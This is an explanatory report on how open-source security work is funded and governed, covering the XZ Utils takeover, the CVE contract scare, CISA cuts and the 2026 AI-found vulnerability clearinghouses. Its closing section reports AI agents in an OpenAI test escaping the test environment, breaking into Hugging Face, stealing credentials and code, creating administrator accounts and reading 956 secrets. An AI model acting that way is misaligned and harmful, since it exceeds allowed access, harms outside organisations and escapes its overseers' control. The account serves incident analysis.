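About a dozen technology companies then each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that companies support, ran it. According to the foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the fund paid two key OpenSSL developers and brought the team together for its first meeting in 15 years. It also gave grants to the projects behind NTP, which keeps computers' clocks in step, and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

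According to OpenSSL (2023), the fund paid for the two developers for three years and for a security audit, but the team always knew this was a stopgap. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year to hire anyone. Since 2020 the project has relied mainly on support contracts with companies that need technical help or fixes for old versions. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time staff, including managers and administrators.

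OpenSSL has 70 customers, so it can lose one without much trouble. It could still lose many at once, because some buy help only while they upgrade from an old version. Support contracts can sustain a project only if companies know they use its software and want someone to call for help. Few small components inside other programs have such customers.

The Linux Foundation replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020 with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which produces security tools, standards and training. After Log4Shell, the OpenSSF drew up a plan that would have cost about $150 million over two years. Companies pledged $30 million at the launch. A related programme, Alpha-Omega, started in 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. It pays for security work at the most important projects and aims to scan thousands of others automatically. It gave its first grant,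 of $300,000, to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, and later paid for a full-time security developer for the Python language. In March 2026, AI and cloud companies committed another $12.5 million to the OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega.

The money has created jobs that did not exist in 2014, but nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented. Scanning code also does little to protect a project whose weak point is its maintainer.

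### How XZ Utils changed hands

Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained XZ Utils largely alone for more than a decade. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, strangers on the project's mailing list complained about how slowly he worked, and one wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project" and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

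Tan soon began approving changes and by 2023 was publishing new versions. In February 2024, more than two years after Tan's first contribution, Tan released a version containing the backdoor and urged Linux distributors to adopt it. Nobody has publicly identified Tan. The strangers who had complained left almost no other trace online, so many investigators suspect they were part of the same operation.

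Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who helps develop the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor five weeks later. He was measuring something else on a test machine when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ, warned distributors and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

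Luck played a large part in this. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund might never have looked, and the backdoor could have reached stable versions within months. It also helped that the software was open, so he could take XZ apart without asking permission. But everyone else had the same access, and no company or agency had publicly raised the alarm. This is also the one case that came to light, so we can't infer from it how often such attempts succeed.

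Collin followed ordinary good advice when he brought in a second maintainer, since a project with only one is fragile. But because he was exhausted, he had only one candidate and little energy to check that candidate's work. A salary might have eased his exhaustion, but it would not have exposed Tan, a competent programmer who could also have applied for a paid job.

Rules about who may take over a project can help with this part of the problem. In April 2024 the OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, disclosed that strangers had sent OpenJS similar emails, asking to become maintainers of one of its projects despite having contributed little. OpenJS had security policies for such requests and gave the senders no access. Nobody has shown that the same people were behind both attempts, and an impostor like Tan, with two years of good work to point to, would have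 been harder to refuse.

Collin took back control of XZ and released a clean version that May.

### One contract behind the CVE catalogue

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given publicly known software flaws their own numbers, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. A hospital can use these numbers to tell whether two alerts concern the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, operates the catalogue, and more than 450 organisations assign the numbers. In *CVE at a Crossroads*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025) credit volunteers with much of the catalogue's growth and note that many board members have given it thousands of hours, though the US government has been the programme's only funder throughout.

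On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up but that MITRE would add no new entries. CISA, which pays for the programme, then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*.

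CISA and MITRE described the cause differently. Hartman, speaking for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, had written on LinkedIn that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. Both could be right if CISA had enough money overall but had not set any aside for CVE.

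A later account by Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, supports this reading. He told CSO Online (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026) that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money in CISA's budget, and that he understood it now had a guaranteed place. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract by March 2026, and the board had heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff". Outsiders cannot check how secure the new arrangement is, because MITRE would not show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly.

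Guaranteed funding is still easier to take away than a place in law. On 29 June 2026, a House committee allowed lawmakers to consider a CVE amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the security company runZero's blog. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA saw some benefit in this but warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt. The catalogue's survival also hasn't settled doubts about its quality. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) found experts sceptical of the agency's plan, partly because CISA had not released the figures needed to measure improvement.

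Others have prepared for another scare. Some board members set up a CVE Foundation to explore independent management, the European Union's cybersecurity agency developed its own system of identifiers, and the company VulnCheck reserved a block of CVE numbers. With these backups, new vulnerabilities would still get identifiers, but several rival systems would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end.

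Leiserson and colleagues therefore propose one successor that several governments, companies and charities would fund and govern together. CISA has argued against private control because software companies have a reason to play down flaws in their own products. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen claimed the leading role for CISA. The worry about companies is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against other governments sharing the cost.

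### The review board and the cuts at CISA

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. It cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, and never published its findings. It had been set up under an executive order by the previous president, so the new administration could stop its work without Congress's consent.

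CISA is hard to abolish because it is based on a 2018 statute, but it is not hard to shrink. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported plans to remove about 1,300 people. By August 2026, nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had been dismissed or had quit, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

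The government gave two main reasons. One was efficiency, the purpose of the wider staff cuts by Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The other was that CISA had strayed from its job. In its 2026 budget request, the White House promised to return the agency to its "core mission" and remove "weaponization and waste". White House officials believed that CISA's earlier work against election misinformation had suppressed conservative views.

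Trump's quarrel with CISA dated back to at least 2020, when he dismissed the agency's first director for rejecting claims that the presidential election had been stolen, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). The efficiency argument is hard to test. DOGE claimed savings of more than $215 billion across the government, but a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, argued that errors in its accounts made the total hard to verify. CISA's misinformation work cannot explain all the cuts, since the people dismissed included specialists who simulated attacks to find weaknesses.

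The evidence of harm is suggestive but comes mostly from critics. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that CISA had become less responsive. The Democrats who asked GAO for an investigation conceded that little was known about the effects. Formal institutions can also depend on particular people, much as OpenSSL did. David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's programme for warning organisations about ransomware, left during this period. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to vulnerabilities, announced a departure in October 2026 after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

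The administration is rebuilding CISA while proposing to cut it again. The agency planned to hire about 300 people in 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that most of them were waiting for security checks in September. The 2027 budget request would cut more than $700 million and nearly 900 more posts, which Clark and Mannix (2026) warn in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* could mean 900 more layoffs. In October, CISA was also missing from the White House's new task force on AI security, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

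CERT/CC has done better, operating on government money since 1988. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts to handle the growing number of flaws found by AI.

### Giving volunteers a permanent home

Several American states have tried to keep volunteers ready between crises. Michigan started its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013 with security professionals it vetted and trained. At first they could deploy only if the governor declared an emergency, which never happened. A 2017 law let the state send them to smaller incidents at towns, schools, non-profits and businesses, and protected them from most lawsuits. Ohio went further in 2019 by placing its Cyber Reserve under the head of the state's National Guard and paying members on active duty.

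These corps give volunteers the legal protection and steady organisation that the Conficker responders lacked. They work best when an attack hits one town or school. In a crisis like Log4Shell, members' employers would need them at the same time as the state did, and the state might get far fewer people than the roster lists.

University clinics are designed for turnover. Supervised students, often earning course credit, help local organisations that cannot afford security staff, as law students do in legal clinics. They leave after a term or two, and new students replace them. Google's charitable arm pledged more than $20 million to such clinics in 2023. A clinic is well suited to helping a small charity plan its backups, but less useful to a hospital attacked in August, when the students are away. Its future also depends on whether the university keeps paying the supervisors after the grant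 ends.

The Shadowserver Foundation, whose free reports national teams rely on, began in 2004 as a volunteer group and became a non-profit with paid staff. The networking company Cisco had covered most of its costs for years, but withdrew in early 2020 and gave it until late May to move its data centre. Shadowserver appealed publicly for help, and companies, non-profits and individual donors paid for the move. Although it had become a permanent organisation, it had no permanent source of income, and it survived because enough users with money learned of the problem in time.

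The Internet Society's *For the Common Good* (2026) argues that open-source maintainers and helpline staff are being worn out by chasing short grants with restrictive conditions. The society's Common Good Cyber Fund is meant to pool money and provide long-term support without those conditions. The society is raising money for this fund, so it has an interest in making the argument, but OpenSSL's experience with sponsors also supports it.

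Other volunteers are preparing for a crisis in which responders cannot reach one another. In *Start your own Internet Resiliency Club*, Aurora describes waking up with no internet or mobile connection, while the people who could repair the network are cut off too. Aurora and Sasha Romijn founded a club in Amsterdam whose members experiment with Meshtastic, a system of small radios that relay text messages to one another. In *Rebooting from scratch*, Sparkes (2025) reports that the members worry about a lack of official plans, particularly after power cuts in Spain and Portugal disrupted essential services.

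In June 2026 Aurora was still teaching others how to start clubs. The radios will help only if enough members keep them charged and remember how to use them, possibly for years without an outage. A partnership with a public body might make this easier. In Waag Futurelab's *NodeNet*, residents of one neighbourhood tested a similar radio network with the city of Amsterdam and a research organisation.

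### Causes of death

Nobody intended the Conficker Working Group to be permanent, yet it lasted about as long as the Cyber Safety Review Board. What a body depends on is therefore a better predictor of how long it will last than whether it is official.

| Responder | What it lost, or nearly lost | Notice outsiders had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Its maintainer's energy | A few emails that hardly anyone read | An impostor gained control, but the project survived |
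| Shadowserver | Its main funder | Weeks | New donors replaced the money |
| CVE catalogue | Its only funder | One day | CISA extended the contract |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Political support | None | The government dismissed its members |
| CISA | Political support | Months | It lost almost a third of its staff but still operates |

The list favours volunteers in one respect, because their failures are easier to miss. Newspapers report when a government closes a board, but a mailing list or small project can end unannounced. We know about OpenSSL and XZ because so much other software depended on them, but we don't know how many groups disappeared before they became important.

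Lost funding is easier to replace than experienced people. Shadowserver and CVE both found funding once their users panicked. The OpenSSL foundation, however, had contracts it could not fulfil, because training someone to work on OpenSSL's code takes years. CISA can refill its posts, but new staff will not have the contacts that people like Stern built up. The most useful help for an exhausted maintainer may therefore be a second trustworthy person who arrives before the crisis.

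A responder can lose political support even while doing its job well. The usual protection is a statute, but CISA has one and still lost almost a third of its staff. Government money can ease volunteers' exhaustion, but it can also expose them to the same risk. Having many small funders reduces the harm from losing any one of them, but someone then has to spend time collecting the money, as Marquess did for OpenSSL.

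## Can one body combine volunteer trust with official backing?

In 2026, AI models began finding flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could fix them. CISA, which might have helped, had recently lost almost a third of its staff. Between May and July, companies, foundations and the US government announced at least six schemes to deal with the surge. Three of them work as clearinghouses: Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation; Athena, run by the security company Chainguard; and Gold Eagle, run by the US Treasury.

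All three are hybrids that bring money, staff or official standing to work that volunteers used to do largely alone. Akrites and Athena quickly collected thousands of reports. By early December, none of the three seemed to have published how many machines had received a fix.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers first complained that AI produced rubbish. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026 he permanently ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, because low-quality AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project.

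Then the reports improved. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF, who dates the change to that spring. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI followed with similar programmes. Robinson thought that even Stenberg had begun to see the value of AI tools for finding flaws. But better reports can also create more work for maintainers, because real flaws need patches while bad reports can be thrown away.

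In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. By August, OpenSSL's security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70, though OpenSSL at least has full-time staff to read them.

Michael Catanzaro handled security reports for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. By July, he found that reports made without AI had become "moderately unusual". GNOME cut the time it allows before disclosure from 90 days to 30, since most maintainers who fixed a flaw during the embargo did so in the first month. It also stopped forwarding reports to GNOME projects that ban AI-generated content. Catanzaro planned to step down in November after six years and was looking for a successor.

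The CVE catalogue gives an idea of overall growth. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, it gained 88,601 entries in 2026 up to 29 October, 125% more than in the same period of 2025. That total includes flaws in commercial software and flaws that people found without AI.

Anthropic's search of open-source projects shows more clearly where work builds up. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's (2026) post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

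| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. Not all the unpatched flaws are neglected, because some reports were only days old and maintainers may have good reasons not to fix others.

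Checking is also slow. Six outside firms reproduce findings and write reports for maintainers. By November they had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by this route. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity.

### Akrites: one address for many companies

Suppose five companies use AI models to look for flaws in picread, the image library with two volunteer maintainers, and all five find the same one in one week. Without a clearinghouse, the maintainers get five differently worded reports and have to work out that the reports describe the same flaw.

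Under Akrites, the companies send their reports to a shared response team instead. Francis Perron, who directs the team, confirmed its four steps on the oss-security list in August:

1. Intake: the team receives the five reports.
2. Deduplication and validation: it merges them and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Remediation: engineers prepare a patch, if possible with picread's maintainers.
4. Synchronised disclosure: the patch goes out through the project's usual channels, which may include the distros list, so that everyone gets it together.

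The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June with 19 founding members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and JPMorganChase. All were companies except the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each member must pay a fee and contribute between one and ten engineers, and that members in the higher of three tiers get more benefits. Akrites therefore has the staff and money that most maintainers lack, but companies that use, sell or scan the software provide nearly all of it.

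Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports, an estimated 30% of them duplicates. If OpenSSL's inbox had the same share, removing duplicates would cut its messages from about 70 a month to 49, still more than five times the old level. Merging reports helps, but the larger gain would have to come from the engineers who write and test patches.

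The reporting platform was still a draft at that point. Robinson's team planned to have members' experts attack it and audit its security before it began taking automated reports in September. The finished software will be free for anyone to use.

### Athena: a company builds the fixes

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, announced Athena on 16 June. Its head of security, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had approached the company because AI models were finding flaws the banks were "not equipped to fix". Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* lists among the founding members the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the accounting firm PwC, and technology companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare.

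Members pool the flaws they find. Athena removes duplicates and sends reports to maintainers in batches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The coalition also rebuilds the affected software in a hardened version before the public hears of a flaw. Chainguard describes further protections, such as blocking attacks on the network, that apply while the permanent fix goes to the maintainers.

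This can protect people sooner than waiting for a busy volunteer. But if members or Chainguard's customers can install the hardened version during the embargo, they get the kind of head start Google and Cloudflare had with Heartbleed. A small company running the same software would stay exposed, and might decide it had to become a customer. Chainguard earns money by being faster than the original project, so it has less reason than a foundation to speed up the project itself.

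Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, also signed the company up to Akrites. Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both bodies too. Shared members make it easier for the two bodies to share information, but each still takes in reports separately, and a flaw reported to one may reach the other under a different description.

### Gold Eagle: the Treasury and a university

An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury to set up a federal clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House announced in mid-July that Gold Eagle was already operating.

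Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform developed in 2020 by CERT/CC, the team founded after the Morris worm. A spokesman for CERT/CC's parent institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC, which may then coordinate disclosure. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a White House official said that engineers from industry and government would then decide which flaws were most urgent and work on fixes, and that administrators were building a way to share the findings without leaks.

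Officials argue that this saves effort, because participants no longer scan for or repair the same flaw separately. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) also promises defenders a ranked list of threats with instructions on what to do. This second point has some merit, because intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign hackers are preparing to use, and no volunteer project can find that out. Lorenc, whose own coalition does much of the same work, still considered it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a flaw and how to respond.

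The clearinghouse also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods. An official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law lapsed.

### "Fix it without you"

The angriest objections to Akrites concern the phrase "maintainer of last resort" in The Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation and Industry Leaders Launch Akrites* (2026). Akrites will take on that role when a critical package has no active maintainer, and will publish fixes itself.

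In a message that Yves-Alexis Perez quoted on the oss-security list, Eli Schwartz reported hearing that Akrites would step in whenever a project did not fix its software fast enough. Schwartz complained that maintainers had gone 20 years without financial support, and that the Linux Foundation's answer was to copy their projects and "fix it without you". David Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the announcement covers only projects with no active maintainer.

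This corrected the rumour but left open who decides that a maintainer is inactive. Sebastian Pipping asked how many weeks without a fix would count. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, pointed to a method published by Alpha-Omega, which also gave Akrites its seed funding. He thought Akrites would probably use it, but he was not answering on its behalf. A published test would help, particularly if the maintainer could contest the result, since a stable library may not need changes for a year.

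Emily Shepherd pointed out that an open-source licence may let anyone copy and change the code without letting them use the project's name, even if the maintainer has disappeared. Aaron Rainbolt called this splitting hairs. He argued that AI had found many flaws in cJSON, an unmaintained library for reading a common data format, and that everyone who used it would stay vulnerable unless somebody stepped in. Akrites could publish its version under a new name if necessary, he said. Rainbolt is probably right that a new name solves the legal problem, but it makes installation harder, because developers would have to switch thousands of programs to an unfamiliar package.

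Jacob Bachmeyer accepted that companies could legitimately pay a team to patch software downstream, as Linux distributors already do. He objected to Akrites appointing itself, which he called "incredibly hostile". He also recalled that the strangers who helped Jia Tan take over XZ had complained that nobody was maintaining it. Maintainers who learned from XZ to distrust such complaints are now hearing a similar one from their industry's main foundation.

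Bachmeyer was replying to a message in which Demi Marie Obenour had explained why companies might want Akrites anyway. They want somebody to guarantee a fix by a certain date. A volunteer might refuse such a contract even for good money, and no single person can be available all the time, so only a team can make that promise. The two sides disagree partly because companies need this guarantee and many volunteers took up the work on the understanding that they would not have to give one.

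Perron was conciliatory and said that Akrites would use projects' existing procedures and do its best to involve maintainers early. But in the same message he said that the team would by default "get a patch ready before any disclosure". Jan Schaumann asked whether this meant disclosure to the public or to the maintainer. He objected that if it meant the maintainer, engineers would be writing the patch without the people who knew the code best. He added that writing the fix is usually easier than producing a precise description with a working demonstration. If he is right, Akrites could do most of its useful work before anyone writes a patch, and then hand over to the maintainers.

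Akrites' secrecy also revived the doubt about keeping AI-found flaws under embargo, a doubt the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet shared. One reply was that the easy flaws will soon run out, and a model will then need guidance from somebody who knows the project to find the rest. If so, embargoes will become more useful again as the software improves.

### Asking maintainers first

Anthropic has tried a different way to deal with the shortage of people to check bug reports. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, October 2026) describes the company's OSS Scanner, which lets projects opt in to receiving AI-written reports that no person has reviewed.

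Opting in matters because the curl project's trouble began with reports it had not asked for. A maintainer who joins has chosen faster reports over more accurate ones. This suits a project with people who can check the findings, but an exhausted volunteer is better off waiting for a reviewed report. Opt-in doesn't help unmaintained projects such as cJSON, which have nobody to accept.

How much accuracy a maintainer gives up is uncertain. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Lorenc similarly told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated". But a developer who had sorted through many AI reports told Corbet that the ratio of useful reports to noise was "impressively bad". These accounts may differ partly because the firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because normal use never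 reaches the faulty code. A maintainer would probably call such a report noise. Anthropic also gives priority to serious findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample.

Unreviewed reports are already common. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard had gone to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises human-reviewed reports where possible, at a pace that maintainers can handle. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was also putting $35 million of credits into a fund for patching important projects, automating the work and removing whole classes of flaw. However, the credits only pay for AI use, and a maintainer with no spare time also needs another person to help.

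### One store, too few analysts

Katie Moussouris helped write the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and her company, Luta Security, sells advice on the subject. She made three main criticisms of Gold Eagle but thought the clearinghouse could provide "real value" if the government ran it well.

Her first criticism was about trust. Researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know people at CISA, but the Treasury has neither those relationships nor any experience coordinating disclosure. Using CERT/CC for intake partly answers this criticism, because researchers can deal with people they already know. But the Treasury still oversees the programme and consults the NSA. A maintainer in another country might reasonably want to know whether the NSA can read reports of unpatched flaws, for the same reason that foreigners worry about China's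 reporting rule.

Her second concern was the shortage of analysts at CERT/CC, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months.

The third danger was that VINCE would collect unpatched flaws in one place. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* asked why anyone would hack a thousand organisations if they could hit "one bug jackpot". It also noted that some of CISA's passwords for its Amazon cloud services had been in a public code repository for six months. CISA does not run VINCE, but the lapse reflects badly on a government programme that has to keep secrets.

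*We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the open letter from Akrites' founders, uses the familiar argument about leaks to conclude almost the opposite, that companies are safer working through one confidential body. Both arguments can be right, because a single store may leak less often but expose far more when it does.

The size of that loss depends on how long reports wait. Suppose 100 new reports arrive every day. A thief who breaks into the store finds about 500 unpatched flaws if each report leaves after five days, and about 6,000 if each waits 60 days. The shortage of analysts therefore makes the store more dangerous as well as slower, and hiring more of them would improve security.

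Separate stores may also share a weakness, because Akrites is building its platform on VINCE's software. An undiscovered flaw in the common code could expose both collections. The audit Robinson planned is therefore useful to CERT/CC, provided the two teams share what they find.

### Would it be better to rebuild CISA?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in" with Gold Eagle. He pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of telling people about vulnerabilities. He wanted the government to restaff the agency and repair its relationships with companies. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so Stamos has a commercial interest in leaving the work to private coalitions, but his argument for CISA does not depend on that interest. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy official at the Department of Homeland Security,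 also saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse.

The government replies that CISA is involved. CISA said in an August fact sheet that it helps run Gold Eagle, and Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, relayed its account of a tool that finds duplicate reports and supports validation. The Treasury's role also has a practical basis, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Neither point explains why the Treasury should lead a programme that covers hospitals, power grids and open-source libraries as well as banks.

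Stamos is right that an existing agency with a statute and established contacts would have been a better home for the clearinghouse. But in the summer of 2026 CISA was short of people, and rebuilding trust with companies takes longer than hiring. A temporary clearinghouse could be justified if it sent money and staff to CERT/CC and CISA, but it would make the original problem worse if it competed with them for the same few experts.

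Whichever agency leads, it can only coordinate those who take part. As Moussouris put it, removing overlap "only works on the people inside the tent", and other researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Lorenc agreed that few people would think of Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw. He expected a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order, but the coalitions and the government had not yet agreed on one.

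### Reports received, patches installed

| Body | Who runs it | Who pays or supplies staff | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Member companies | Thousands of reports by August, about 30% of them duplicates |
| Athena | Chainguard | Chainguard and other members | 2,000 patches in 500 projects at launch in June; over 40,000 findings by July |
| Gold Eagle | The US Treasury, with other agencies | The US government, with help from industry | None apparent |

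Athena has the most impressive figures, but they come from Chainguard and mostly measure input. Chainguard (2026) said in July that the coalition had doubled its intake in three weeks and that 42% of the flaws submitted were serious. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a later example, also about speed of discovery, in which Athena validated more than a dozen flaws in a single project during one six-hour run with Mythos. The 2,000 patches are closer to a result, but the figure does not show how many the original projects accepted.

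Counting reports can even reward failure, because duplicates make a clearinghouse look busier. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Akrites' founders chose a better measure when they wrote that their success would be "measured in patch deployment, not publication", since attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch. Publishing a patch may therefore put anyone who has not installed it in more danger than before. Moussouris urged Gold Eagle to record how long patching took before its clearinghouse opened, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

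Such a record already exists for some software. For example, it took 30 days for half of Log4j's users to download a fixed version. Sonatype, a founding member of Akrites, could use its download records to calculate the same figure for each Java component flaw that Akrites handles. If the typical time fell well below 30 days for flaws of similar severity, that would be good evidence that Akrites was working. Shadowserver's daily scans could sometimes serve the same purpose for internet-facing machines.

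Neither method would find a copy of picread inside a hospital scanner or a camera. Only the manufacturer or the owner can report whether those machines have the patch, and owners often do not know that their machines contain the library.

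## How was the AI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face handled?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack other systems. AI agents are programs that let a language model act on a computer by itself. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of source code.

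Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Six days later, OpenAI noticed a break-in to its own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

### Two halves of one incident

In the timeline below, OpenAI's side comes from its technical report, published on 26 August, and Hugging Face's side comes mainly from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date when Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

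| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server. They take it offline, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 11–13 | Agents break in over a weekend. Staff detect them and cut them off on the 13th | Nobody notices that agents are attacking another company |
| 16 | Announces an attack by unknown AI agents | |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
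| 19 | | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. They begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 | Replies that it has already revoked two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to revoke them |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first message to 16 July, based on the company's talk at the Black Hat conference in August. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim.

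At that point each company had information the other needed. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and knew which credentials the attacker had touched. It suspected that the attacker had adapted a tool for security research, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI knew that its agents had recently taken over one of its servers, but it did not know that they had then attacked another company.

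Hugging Face may already have had the decisive clue. On 20 July it told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used to store files. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name, or whether someone outside the company would have recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July and had mentioned it in reply to OpenAI's question, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner.

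Those three days mattered because OpenAI's tests were still running. On 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including keys to its own systems, in the five and a half hours between the first alert and when staff began stopping the tests.

No third party could have connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but OpenAI didn't know it had harmed anyone, so it had made no report to compare with Hugging Face's. OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the server software the agents had taken over, about a flaw in its product on 6 July, five days before the break-in. Hugging Face's public announcement contained no server or account names that other companies could have looked for in their own records. Making the connection would have required private records from both companies, and before 19 July nobody had a reason to ask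 OpenAI for its records.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This gives the company a little too much credit. OpenAI later said that the actions that set off the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. WDEZ reported in a news summary that OpenAI detected the activity only after the intrusion was over and the FBI knew about it.

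In the first hours of 20 July, soon after OpenAI understood what had happened, its staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the main model or closely related models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and committed to notifying the services' owners directly.

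### Three early warnings

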